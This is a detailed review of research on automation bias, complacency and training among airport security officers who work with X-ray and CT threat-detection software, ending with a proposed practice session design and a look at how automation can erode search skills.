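The 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues included items that the software missed. In their summary, they write that officers also missed most of these items because they over-relied on the software. This is the most direct claim of over-reliance among working airport officers, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

The researchers randomly assigned the 100 officers to three groups and analysed results from 98. Two groups had the simulated EDSCB, one seeing electronic devices in trays and the other seeing them inside packed bags. The third group saw the trays without the software. Each officer judged 384 images, of which 16 contained a bomb, and the software left 4 of those bombs unmarked. Officers missed 60% of these unmarked bombs when the devices were in trays and 82% when they were inside bags.

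Whether this is over-reliance depends on how many of these bombs officers would have missed without the software. In the trays, the group with software found about 54% of the bombs and the group without it found significantly fewer, so officers without software missed more than 46%. If the unmarked bombs were about as hard to find as the others, the software can account for at most about 14 of the 60 percentage points. The same estimate can't be made for the packed bags, because no group searched them without software.

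The published averages also allow a rough test against the benchmark. In this experiment, an alarm multiplied the odds of a bomb by about 8, and no alarm divided them by about 3.6. Officers should therefore have demanded about 29 times as much evidence to reject an unmarked image as a marked one. Under the standard model behind d′, their hits and false alarms imply that they demanded only about 1.3 times as much for trays and 1.5 times as much for bags. They treated marked and unmarked images far too similarly, which is under-reliance.

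This calculation from group averages is weakened by the fact that officers were also looking for guns and knives, and rejected some harmless bags for reasons unrelated to bombs. But those bags would have to make up nearly all the harmless bags rejected without an alarm to close a gap this large. A more natural reading is that the bombs were very hard to see and officers were reluctant to reject any bag on weak evidence, with or without a frame. That would explain why they missed unmarked bombs and dismissed correct alarms in the same session.

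The difficulty of the image still matters. Officers passed 91% of harmless unmarked images when the devices were in trays and 97% when they were in bags, so they became more willing to pass everything, dangerous or not. Huegli and colleagues argue that people who can't judge an image on their own rely on the software, and they cite earlier studies in which omission errors rose with task complexity. They also call the high reliance rational, since nearly all the unmarked images were free of bombs. It is hard to call rational reliance over-reliance, unless one judges it by the bombs that got through.

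### Time pressure and expectation

To separate complacency from automation bias, researchers need to see how people search as well as what they decide. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) showed 45 novices each greyscale image for a fifth of a second. Participants then had to explore the image by moving a small window across it with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the bag they had inspected before deciding.

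Half the bags contained a gun or a knife. One group had 10 seconds for each bag and the other had 5. For half of the session, an aid that was 85% reliable indicated whether the bag contained a threat, but not where. In each block of 60 bags, it gave eight false alarms and missed one weapon.

With the aid, participants ended their searches of harmless bags sooner and uncovered less of each bag. People worry about this behaviour, but it isn't necessarily complacency. Half of the bags contained a weapon when participants searched without the aid, compared with only 1 in 23 of the bags that the aid called safe. Some reduction in effort was therefore reasonable, but the experiment doesn't establish how much. It also can't show whether the shorter searches caused participants to miss any weapons, because each participant saw only two bags in which the aid had missed one, both near the end of a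 block.

The aid did lower overall accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%. Estimates worked back from the averages suggest that participants judged roughly 90% of the dangerous bags correctly with or without the aid, but that their accuracy on harmless bags fell from about 87% to 83% with it, probably because they accepted some of its false alarms.

Time pressure did more damage than the aid. Accuracy fell from 90.4% in the slower group to 83.7% in the faster one, mainly because hurried participants missed more weapons. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that hurried participants relied more on the aid. The aid alone had a sensitivity of 2.59, while the hurried group averaged 1.96, so these participants would have done better to follow it every time. These scores use d<sub>a</sub>, a relative of d′ that allows dangerous bags to vary more in appearance than harmless ones. *Detection measures for visual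 inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites evidence that d<sub>a</sub> suits baggage screening better than d′, so calculations with d′ are approximate.

Earlier experiments found that people under extreme time pressure follow an aid more closely. Rieger and colleagues point out that those experiments applied much stronger pressure than theirs did, and that their own task was fairly easy. As a queue grows, officers may therefore start searching less before they start deferring to the software.

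Hurried participants did rely on their own expectations about where weapons would be. In each half of the session, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With 5 seconds, participants did 4.8 percentage points better when the weapon was in that quarter, but with 10 seconds they found weapons equally well wherever they were. A frame marking a location creates an even stronger expectation about where to look, so time pressure might make miscues more harmful. The experiment couldn't test this because its aid marked no locations.

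### More accurate software

In Zhou's subway simulation, the students' advantage over the software shrank as it became more accurate. Zhou's explanation is that the software was approaching their own ability, a d′ of roughly 2. The benchmark adds a comparison that Zhou doesn't make, given here for plain "Danger" and "Safe" messages:

| Software accuracy | d′ of software alone | d′ of students with software | Best possible d′ for a person at 2.0 |
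|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | about 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.68 | about 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 2.56 | about 2.8 | 3.2 |

The students fell below the ideal at every level, though a plain alarm accounts for some of the gap. With the 70% software, they apparently did no better than they would have alone, so they outperformed the software by a large margin mostly because it was poor. But the study had no condition without software, so the figure of 2.0 is an estimate, and each row is based on six people.

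The interviews bear more directly on complacency. Students with the 70% software felt they had to check every "Safe" image carefully. Those with the 90% software said they were willing to follow its advice, and they gave their highest ratings to the mode that hid "Safe" images. Only one of these differences in ratings was statistically significant. Still, students were more willing to stop checking when the software was better, which is consistent with both a sensible response to its accuracy and complacency.

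### Can officers become complacent when so many alarms are false?

Huegli and colleagues (2025) think the officers in their later experiment had no chance to stop thinking about the images, because the software's alarms were wrong so often. Only 48 of the 80 alarms were correct. The officers were good at telling correct alarms from wrong ones, and the researchers take this as a sign that the officers were thinking about the images. The officers' trust ratings fit this view, averaging only about 3 out of 7 even though the software was right about 91% of the images.

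Officers can learn from false alarms not to trust every alarm, since an officer who rejected every framed bag without looking would notice that many contained nothing. But complacency is mainly a danger when there is no alarm, and officers can't learn from false alarms how often the software misses an item. Software with a low threshold can raise many false alarms and hardly ever miss, so its officers might doubt every frame but trust every unmarked image.

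In the better evidence from 2025, officers found most of the bombs the software missed. But depending on the group, 11% to 18% of the unmarked images contained a bomb, gun or knife, so an officer who stopped searching them would have passed prohibited items every few minutes.

The 2022 results also don't fit well with the 2025 argument that false alarms keep officers alert. The 2022 software had the same hit rate of 75%, and only 12 of its 46 alarms were correct. By that argument, the 2022 officers should have been more alert than the 2025 officers, but they missed far more of the unmarked bombs. Either false alarms don't prevent complacency, or the 2022 officers weren't complacent but couldn't see bombs inside electronic devices. The second explanation is more plausible. It is consistent with the 2025 argument but undermines the 2022 claim about over-reliance.

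The opposite worry is that good software misses threats so rarely that officers stop looking for the ones it misses. In the earlier example of a million bags with 100 real threats, the software leaves 10 threats among about 950,000 unmarked bags. An officer who inspected 100,000 unmarked images a year would encounter about one missed threat annually. If the software's hit rate were 99% instead of 90%, she would encounter one a decade. TIP would give her more practice at finding missed threats only if the software left some projected items unmarked.

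An EDSCB alone is unlikely to have this effect, because the officer still has to find guns and knives in the unmarked images. An APIDS removes much of that reason to search. The worry is therefore most serious at lanes with both programs, where officers still view every image but seldom find anything in the unmarked ones.

Some research supports the worry indirectly. Huegli and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which people made omission errors mainly with aids that had high hit rates. Rieger's participants searched less when they had an aid, and Zhou's became more willing to delegate when the aid was accurate. *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (Liechty, 2019) used a simulated luggage task to compare an aid that helps people gather information with one that helps them decide. Its results, however, didn't fit the "lumberjack" hypothesis, which holds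 that the more a machine does, the worse people perform when it fails.

None of these experiments reproduces the conditions at an APIDS lane, because each used software with many errors, a large share of dangerous bags, or students. A direct test would show the same rare items to two groups of working officers, one with an accurate APIDS and one with no software. It would then compare how many of the items that the APIDS did not mark were found by each group. The group without software is essential because rarity alone lowers detection, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes.

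Such a test is hard to run because machine misses are rare. If 1% of images contain an item and the software marks 90% of those items, it misses one in every 1,000 images on average, and each officer in the 2022 experiment judged only 384. Recording eye movements would help, because it would show how thoroughly the officer searched every unmarked image, whether or not it contained an item. CASRA's unpublished eye-tracking experiment is the closest anyone has come to this. Even so, a shorter search with APIDS would not by itself prove complacency. That also depends on how thoroughly an unmarked bag should be searched, which is for the airport and its regulator to decide, not the officer.

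## Training methods that aim to prevent over-reliance

Once an airport has decided how thoroughly officers should search unmarked images, it has to keep them searching that thoroughly even though the software rarely misses anything. Trainers can tell officers how often the software errs, warn them about automation bias, have them practise with software that makes mistakes, or hold them accountable for checking its results. Practice with failures has the most direct supporting evidence, but most of that evidence comes from students supervising a simulated spacecraft. No published experiment appears to have tested whether training working security officers in alarm resolution or machine errors improves their detection. Huegli and colleagues identified this as an open question in 2025.

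### Telling officers the error rates

An officer who knows the software's hit rate and false alarm rate can, in principle, work out how much to trust an alarm or the lack of one. Researchers often give officers these figures before an experiment, but usually give them to every participant, so nobody can tell what difference the figures made.

The closest thing to a test of these methods with working officers is a study of teaching them general facts about the software. In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) randomly assigned 33 officers to receive either basic or detailed information about an APIDS. The officers then took a knowledge test and explained X-ray images on which the software had made correct or incorrect suggestions. Officers given detailed information knew more about the software but were no better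 at explaining what it had done. Staufer and colleagues suggest discussing examples of the software's decisions with officers, or letting them practise with it at a computer or on the job.

The experiment had only 33 officers, so a modest improvement could easily have gone undetected. It also didn't measure whether the officers found more weapons, and someone can use a tool well without being able to explain it.

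The detailed information didn't raise trust in the software overall. But among the officers who received it, those who liked working with technology trusted the software more. Staufer and colleagues think the same facts may raise some officers' trust in the software and lower that of others. If so, giving everyone the same fact sheet could make some officers' trust more accurate and that of others less accurate.

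How a trainer states the error rate probably matters too. For example, software might have a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% at a checkpoint where 1% of bags contain an item it should detect. Of 10,000 bags, 100 would contain an item, and the software would miss 10 of them and leave 9,405 harmless bags unmarked. A trainer could truthfully tell officers that the software misses one item in ten, or that about one unmarked image in 940 contains an item. Officers need the second figure to judge a particular unmarked image, but they could also take it as a reason to hurry. Accurate disclosure could therefore make officers less careful if they had thought the software was worse.

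A recent medical trial had a more encouraging result from showing physicians how accurate an AI's advice was likely to be in each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes how 72 physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

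The physicians received both kinds of information together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which three cases to distrust. But trainers can't teach a display feature, so an airport would have to build an equivalent into the officer's screen. Students in Zhou's small subway simulation did worse with graded messages than with plain ones, which is a reason to test the feature first.

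### Warning officers about automation bias

A warning is supposed to make officers notice when they are deferring to the software and look again. A busy training department would probably choose this method because it costs little and fits on a slide.

In the main review of over-reliance on automation, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects both experts and novices, whether they work alone or in teams. They also found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it. Security officers face similar demands when they have to judge a frame, search the rest of the image and keep a queue moving.

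In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi's team, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can do and how to evaluate their output critically. This extensive training often makes the trial relevant to arguments about AI training. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

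| | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If the wrong advice lowered the reasoning score only in the three cases that contained it, the score in those cases fell by about 28 points.

The trial doesn't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done worse still. Automation bias also may not explain the whole difference between the two groups. The group with error-free advice had correct help in all six cases and the other group in only three, so the second group would have scored lower even if its members had ignored every wrong recommendation. A third group working without AI would have shown how much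 of the loss came from following bad advice and how much from missing out on good advice. The trial does show that, even after a substantial course in critical evaluation, people given some wrong advice perform well below those given only correct advice.

An instruction to perform a specific action may work better than a general warning such as "beware of automation bias", because the officer doesn't have to work out what to do. CASRA (2025) recommends instructing officers to inspect the entire image after an EDSCB alarm, because miscues caused officers to miss knives. The recommendation is sensible, but it is based on an experiment on the errors, and nobody has tested the instruction itself.

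### Letting officers meet failures in practice

Each time an aid gives correct advice, people trust it a little more and check it a little less. Nothing bad happens, so the habit grows. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe this loop in *Misuse of automation*, along with an opposing one in which a failure reduces trust and makes people check again. They found that failures have a much stronger effect than correct advice.

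Officers seldom find out when the software misses something, so months of work can strengthen their trust in it even if it has failed in front of them. In practice sessions, officers can encounter these misses and be told about them.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded. The students supervised a simulated life support system on a spacecraft. When something broke, an aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it, so the researchers could count how often they checked. The students also had two minor tasks to keep them busy.

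The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check. During training, the aid detected all ten faults for half of the students and missed two of the ten for the rest. After each 20-minute unit, an experimenter gave the second group feedback on the faults they had detected. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

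| | Warned only | Warned, and met misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three in four | about three in four |

The 80% figure is the best evidence that a warning isn't enough, because these students had heard that same day that the aid could fail. Yet by the second miss they did nearly as well as the others, so they apparently learned from one failure in the test what the other group had learned from two in training. An officer who overlooks her first machine miss at work usually doesn't get the chance to learn from it.

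The result may reflect what the students knew as well as what they had experienced. By the time of the first miss in the test, the warned-only group had watched the aid detect 19 out of 19 faults, while the other group had watched it detect 17 out of 19. A simple rule for estimating probability from a short record (add one to the failures and two to the total) gives about a 5% chance of a miss for the first group and 14% for the second, so the warned-only students had good reason to expect fewer misses. Separating the effects of experience and information would have required a group that was told the aid missed two faults in ten but never saw it happen. If that group had done as well as the students who saw the misses, disclosure would be a much easier way to get the same benefit.

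The groups were also tiny, at about ten people each, so the size of the effect is uncertain even if its direction isn't.

Encountering misses did not stop students from following the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and Manzey found the reverse in an earlier experiment, also with 24 participants, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, though the training didn't necessarily eliminate complacency. They did not check more when the aid reported no fault. In both experiments, people who caught the aid making one kind of mistake became more careful only about that kind.

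Another team tested this with 45 people in a similar simulation. Participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, often misdiagnosed faults, or often missed them. In a three-hour test a week later, all of them encountered both a misdiagnosis and a miss. Those who had trained with the miss-prone aid showed very high automation bias when the aid misdiagnosed a fault. Across all groups, participants made many more errors of this kind after a misdiagnosis than after a miss. The groups trusted the aid to different degrees after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

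A course should include every kind of error that officers will meet, as Bahner and colleagues also conclude. Showing officers only machine misses could leave them just as ready to accept a wrong frame. It is harder to tell why the differences in trust disappeared. The effects of training may wear off, or people may just sensibly revise their opinion of an aid once they see how it performs.

Reichenbach and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 88 engineering students who had first passed a test on diagnosing faults unaided. Again the researchers warned everyone to cross-check. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure. The students who saw the early failure also checked slightly more of the readings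 they needed, 97% compared with 92%. In the groups that worked for two hours, this difference lasted throughout.

Students were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. But only 11 students made the error, and 20 diagnoses are few compared with the hundreds of images an officer views in a shift. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also concluded that failures affect people more strongly than good experience does.

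Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, six hadn't opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened every one, but when the researchers questioned them immediately afterwards, four seemed to have taken in little of what they had looked at. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking without seeing". Practice that only makes people check more will therefore not prevent every error, because someone can check without thinking about the result.

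### How far the spacecraft results apply to X-ray images

A machine miss at the checkpoint closely matches a fault the spacecraft aid failed to report, because in both cases the person has to find the problem unprompted. A wrong diagnosis is a looser match for a false alarm, in that both give the person something specific to check and reject. A miscue has no good equivalent with the spacecraft aid, because the officer has to reject the frame and also find a threat the software has not marked.

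The main difference is that a student who clicked on the right readings had the answer in front of her, provided she paid attention and knew how to interpret them, whereas an officer can look straight at a knife from an unfamiliar angle and not recognise it. Practice with failures might make officers search unmarked images for longer, but that helps only with items they can recognise. The benefit at a checkpoint could therefore be much smaller than the drop from 80% to 18%.

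Students in the simulation also had an aid that rarely gave false advice, so the danger was that they would accept its advice too easily. Officers, by contrast, already dismiss many correct explosives alarms, and a course that showed them one false alarm after another might make this worse. Any exercise that shows officers the software's failures also has to show them its successes.

The finding most likely to apply to security officers is that people learn about the particular kind of failure they encounter. It appeared in several experiments, and it fits the reasonable assumption that people judge each of a tool's functions by how well the tool performs it. But it has not been tested with officers, so we can say only that it is likely to apply to them.

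These results conflict less than they may seem to with Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that training can't *prevent* automation bias, since some people in every experiment still made errors after meeting failures. Parasuraman and Manzey also wrote of "simple practice", which better describes practising with an aid that always works than with one that fails. Manzey helped to write both the review and the reports of the experiments, so he presumably saw no conflict. A course designer can fairly expect training to reduce over-reliance, and should plan other safeguards for what remains.

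Medical schools have started to combine explanation with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then used a chatbot in a purpose-built exercise. An airport that already has computer-based image training could easily run a similar pilot for officers.

### Holding officers accountable for checking

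People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to check it first. In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants showed less automation bias when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This was a laboratory study, and participants knew they would have to explain themselves soon afterwards.

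Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had less success with professional pilots in 1998. Telling pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation. Conscientious pilots may feel accountable and check their instruments whatever their employer tells them. Professionals may also be hard to influence in this way because they already know their mistakes have consequences.

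Accountability could increase over-reliance, depending on what officers are accountable for. An officer whose supervisor watches the length of the queue has a reason to pass unmarked bags quickly. If the supervisor instead compares her decisions with the software's, she has a reason to agree with it, because she can excuse a missed knife by saying the machine didn't mark it, but has no such excuse for overruling a correct alarm.

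Holding officers accountable for missed items is fairer but gives them little to learn from, because real machine misses are so rare. It could also make them reject more harmless bags to protect themselves. An airport could instead hold officers accountable for how they check. At an APIDS lane, for instance, an officer might have to name the framed object before dismissing the alarm. That takes a few seconds and leaves a record that a supervisor can discuss with her. It is harder to record how she checked an unmarked image, because she clicks "OK" whether she searched it carefully or only glanced at it.

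### A practice session, worked out as an illustration

The following example session is invented and untested. It is for officers at a lane with both an EDSCB and an APIDS, where every explosives alarm leads to a further search and the officer resolves weapons alarms. Each officer judges 120 images, with up to 15 seconds per image and about 10 seconds for feedback on each. The session takes 50 minutes, about a seventh of the 6 hours of image training that European rules require every six months.

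| Display | What the bag contains | Images |
|---|---|---|
| No frame | Nothing prohibited | 68 |
| No frame | An item the software should have marked (machine miss) | 8 |
| No frame | An item outside the remit of both programs | 4 |
| Frame | A prohibited item in the frame and nothing else (correct alarm) | 17 |
| Frame | A prohibited item in the frame and another elsewhere | 3 |
| Frame | Nothing prohibited (false alarm) | 17 |
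| Frame | Nothing prohibited in the frame, but an item elsewhere (miscue) | 3 |

Half of the 40 frames are correct, so an officer can't do well by accepting them all or dismissing them all. More importantly, the chance of finding an item outside a frame is 15% whatever the software shows, so officers do well only if they finish the search every time. Of the 80 images without a frame, 12 contain an item. Of the 20 images with a correct frame, 3 contain an item elsewhere, as do 3 of the 20 with a wrong frame.

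If the proportions differed, officers could learn a shortcut that wouldn't work on the job, as Huegli and colleagues suspect happened in their miscue group. For instance, if correct alarms never came with a second item, officers would learn to stop searching as soon as they had confirmed the first.

The computer should show the images in a random order that differs for each officer. If the trainer put all the machine misses in one block, officers would soon learn to search unmarked images closely, and would do so until the block ended. At work, they get no warning of which error is coming. Giving each officer a different order also keeps colleagues from passing on the sequence.

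Feedback after each image should cover the officer's decision and the software's output separately, because either can be right when the other is wrong. For example, an officer might dismiss an APIDS frame around an umbrella handle but pass the bag without noticing a knife elsewhere in it. The feedback should confirm that she judged the frame correctly, then show her the knife she missed. If it only told her she was wrong, she might learn to trust the frame next time.

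Explosives frames need different scoring. The rule at this lane is to send the bag to a further search, so the officer should get full credit for doing that even if the bag turns out to be harmless. If the computer counted the search as an error, the session would train her to dismiss explosives alarms.

When an officer misses an item, the computer could tell her that the image contains one and ask her to click on it before showing where it is. If she finds it at once, she probably ended her search too early or wasn't paying attention. If she still can't find it, she needs more image training. This test is rough, but it doesn't require an eye tracker.

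The trainer also has to explain that the session exaggerates how often the software fails. In the session, the software misses a threat in one image in 15, while at a checkpoint it might do so in one in 1,000. Officers who assumed the same rate at work would expect several misses an hour, and might relax again when none appeared. Short sessions spread over the year would probably prevent this better than one long session.

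An airport could test the idea by randomly assigning half of its officers to this mix and half to ordinary image practice of the same length, and giving both groups the same facts about the software. Tests a week later and several months later would show whether any benefit lasted. The airport would need to count rejected harmless bags as well as detected items. If the first group found more items only because it rejected more bags of every kind, the session would have made officers more suspicious but no better at noticing when the software was wrong.

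## Keeping the skill to find items without the machine

Practice with software that makes mistakes can teach officers when to doubt it, but they still have to find any weapon it misses or was never designed to look for. They need much the same skill to judge what a frame has marked. And if an APIDS fails at a lane with image on alarm only, officers used to seeing a few images an hour must suddenly read them all.

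According to Hügli and colleagues, the benefit of an aid depends on how reliable it is and how well people perform without it. Officers who search poorly gain the most when the software marks the right object, but they are also the least likely to notice when it marks the wrong one or misses an item.

### Knowing the items and coping with the image

An officer has to know which items are prohibited and what they look like in an X-ray image. She also has to recognize them when they lie at an unusual angle, overlap with other objects or sit in a crowded bag. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006), in *The role of recurrent CBT for increasing aviation security screeners' visual knowledge*, measured these two abilities separately in 334 officers, before and after two years of computer-based training. Most trained for 20 minutes at least twice a week.

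The knowledge test had 160 images. Half contained prohibited items of all kinds, always in an easy view. The other test used only typical guns and knives, but varied the rotation, overlap and clutter across 256 images. Officers' d′ rose by 85.0% on the knowledge test and by 22.7% on the other.

The study had no untrained group for comparison, so other changes over the two years may account for some of the improvement. But these officers had already worked for 7.5 years on average, and their 85% gain suggests they still had plenty to learn. This is plausible because officers rarely see a real bomb or find out what they have missed.

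Hardmeier and colleagues conclude that airports should test applicants' ability to cope with difficult images before hiring them, because training improves this ability less than it improves knowledge of the items. That knowledge depends more on practice, so officers probably lose it first if they stop practising. The study can't confirm this, because everyone in it kept training.

Officers also need to recognise harmless objects, especially when they have to decide whether a frame is right. CASRA asked 15 officers to classify framed objects in X-ray images as threats or everyday objects, and then to name them. They classified 96% of the everyday objects correctly and named 82%, but individual naming scores ranged from 54% to 96%. Officers with higher naming scores tended to raise fewer false alarms in a simulated baggage test. A correlation among 15 people doesn't prove that learning to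 name objects would reduce false alarms, but the scores show that some working officers have a lot to learn about everyday objects.

### What training at a computer achieves

The most detailed evidence comes from a six-month study of 372 officers at two mid-size European airports. At each airport, one group trained with X-Ray Tutor, a program that CASRA supplies, and the other used a different commercial program. Officers trained for about 20 minutes a week, or nearly 9 hours in total, somewhat more than the European minimum.

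X-Ray Tutor adapts to each officer. It first shows an item in an easy view. Once the officer detects the item reliably, the program rotates it, covers more of it and puts it in a more crowded bag. After each decision, the officer learns whether she was right and can compare the X-ray image of the item with a photograph.

All the officers took a 256-image test at the start, after three months and after six. Half of the prohibited items in the test also appeared in X-Ray Tutor. The other half were similar in shape but new to the officers. The table gives the improvement in d′ over the first three months as an effect size, which is the average gain divided by the spread of the scores. Researchers usually call 0.8 or more a large effect.

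| | Items in X-Ray Tutor | Similar items not in X-Ray Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Airport 1, X-Ray Tutor (97 officers) | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| Airport 1, other program (112 officers) | no significant change | no significant change |
| Airport 2, X-Ray Tutor (84 officers) | 1.77 | 1.24 |
| Airport 2, other program (79 officers) | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Bombs were the hardest items to detect at first, but after six months of X-Ray Tutor, officers detected complete bombs slightly better than guns. Knives improved least. Officers got better at both easy and rotated views, but the gap between the two didn't close. This fits Hardmeier's finding that the ability to cope with difficult images is harder to train.

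The gains on new items matter most for everyday work, because no library contains every weapon. But these items closely resembled the ones in the training, so the result is only weak evidence that the gains extend to weapons with an unfamiliar shape.

It also matters that Adrian Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, co-wrote both this study and Hardmeier's, and that both used X-Ray Tutor. The comparison between programs is the weakest part, because the researchers logged officers' hours on X-Ray Tutor but relied on the authority and the security companies to report hours for the other groups. X-Ray Tutor also had a larger image library and more views of each item, so its better results are hard to credit to the adaptive method alone. An airport can safely conclude that 20 minutes of training a week can greatly improve detection, but that some programs achieve little in that time.

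A much larger analysis, which Canada's screening authority funded, followed 5,717 officers over four years. They took the same kind of test every year and trained with X-Ray Tutor for varying amounts of time in between. Detection of guns, knives, bombs and other items improved strongly with training, both when the researchers compared different officers and when they followed the same ones over time. Keener officers may have trained more, which would make the comparison between officers exaggerate the effect of training. Following the same officers reduces this problem.

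All these officers were learning to search without an aid. The studies show that training builds the skill, but not how much training would preserve it in someone who works with good software all day.

### Reading CT images

With CT, an officer can rotate the image of a bag to see an item from a better angle, or slice it to remove whatever lies in front. In principle, both tools help with the difficulties that training reduces least.

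Officers seem to keep most of their skill when they move to CT. CASRA (2017) reported that skill with flat images largely transferred to rotatable ones, even in officers with no training or experience in 3D. They took about four seconds longer per image, and officers who already had 3D experience were no faster. At 200 bags an hour, an officer has 18 seconds per bag, so four extra seconds could noticeably slow a lane.

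Whether officers detect more with CT depends partly on image quality. Hättenschwiler (2018), in *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage*, points out that even if officers did only as well with 3D images as with 2D, officers and software together would do better, because 3D scanners are better at detecting explosives automatically. In this earlier work, poorer image quality seemed to reduce the benefit of 3D for officers.

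A 2025 experiment described by CASRA therefore used images of the same quality for both groups. Researchers randomly assigned 51 hold baggage officers to see either two fixed views or a 3D image they could rotate and slice. Each officer judged 256 bags, half of which contained a bomb. The 3D group had a clearly higher d′ with no significant difference in false alarms, and 3D helped especially with crowded bags. The 3D group took significantly longer only on harmless bags that were very cluttered. None of the officers had worked with 3D hold baggage scanners before, so the 3D group achieved these results after a brief introduction.

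The officers tested did have extensive experience with flat images. A recruit who starts on CT has no such experience to draw on, so these results are a poor guide to how much training she needs. Hold baggage officers also normally inspect only bags that the software has flagged, much as cabin officers would with image on alarm only. The experiment gave them a mixture of dangerous and harmless bags to judge, but it didn't measure how years of seeing only flagged bags had affected their skill.

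Manufacturers of CT scanners choose their own colours, opacity and alarm markings, so the same bag can look quite different on two machines. CASRA has built browser-based simulators of particular scanners and is preparing a generic one to teach officers image interpretation before they learn a specific machine. That order seems sensible for airports with several makes of scanner, though officers would still need practice on the one they use.

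### Training and an aid compared

A CASRA study bears on whether a good aid could make much of this training unnecessary. CASRA tested both training and an aid with 46 Dutch and 21 Swiss customs employees who inspect X-ray images of cargo containers. One group had neither training nor an aid, one trained without an aid, and one trained and took the tests with an aid. Participants in the two training groups agreed to two 15-minute sessions a week for four months.

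The aid drew frames around suspected cigarettes, weapons and drugs. The software was still in development, so experts placed the frames by hand. They marked 75% of the illicit goods and put false alarms on 25% of the images that contained none. A quarter of the 96 images in this part of the test contained illicit goods, so half of the alarms were correct.

Training raised the hit rate in both countries without affecting false alarms. The group with the aid found more items than the group without it, by about the same margin before and after training, so the benefits of the aid and training added up. The aid helped most with guns, perhaps because they were small and easy to overlook.

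Another aid looked for anomalies in the structure of the container. With it, participants found more of the goods hidden in the structure but missed more of those in the freight, which the aid didn't cover. The researchers suggest that it drew attention away from the freight. An airport whose software detects only some kinds of item should expect a similar risk, and can't assume that officers will pay more attention to the rest.

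The study came close to testing whether people learn less when they train with an aid. If they did, the aided group's lead should have shrunk over the four months, and it didn't shrink significantly. But the groups were small, and the aided group never took a test without the aid, so its members could have become better at using the frames without becoming better at finding items themselves. One more test with the frames switched off would have helped to settle this.

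### How automation can erode the skill

Officers can lose practice at searching even if they still view every image. When the software marks most of the weapons, officers spend more time checking those marks and less time looking for items themselves. Experienced officers may lose some of their skill, while recruits may never learn to search properly. The two groups need different training, since experienced officers may need only a refresher.

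Officers lose practice much more abruptly under "image on alarm only", where they see a bag's image only if it triggers an alarm. If 5% of bags trigger one, officers see one image in twenty. Most of the images they no longer see are of bags without a real or test item. For example, if 100 of 10,000 bags contain such an item and the software marks 90 of them, officers see 90 of the 100 images with an item but only 410 of the 9,900 without one.

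| What officers see | Every image | Image on alarm only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bags | 9,900 | 410 |
| Items the software marked | 90 | 90 |
| Items the software missed | 10 | 0 |
| Total images | 10,000 | 500 |

Officers still see nine in ten of the prohibited items, but only 4% of the harmless bags. Those harmless bags aren't typical, because each contains something that triggered the software. An officer could gradually lose her sense of what an ordinary bag looks like, which would make it harder to notice when something is out of place. She also gets no practice searching an image without a frame.

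An officer who used to view 100,000 images a year would now see 5,000. The airport could send her the alarms from 20 lanes to keep her busy, but then the other 19 officers would see none, and all her images would still have frames.

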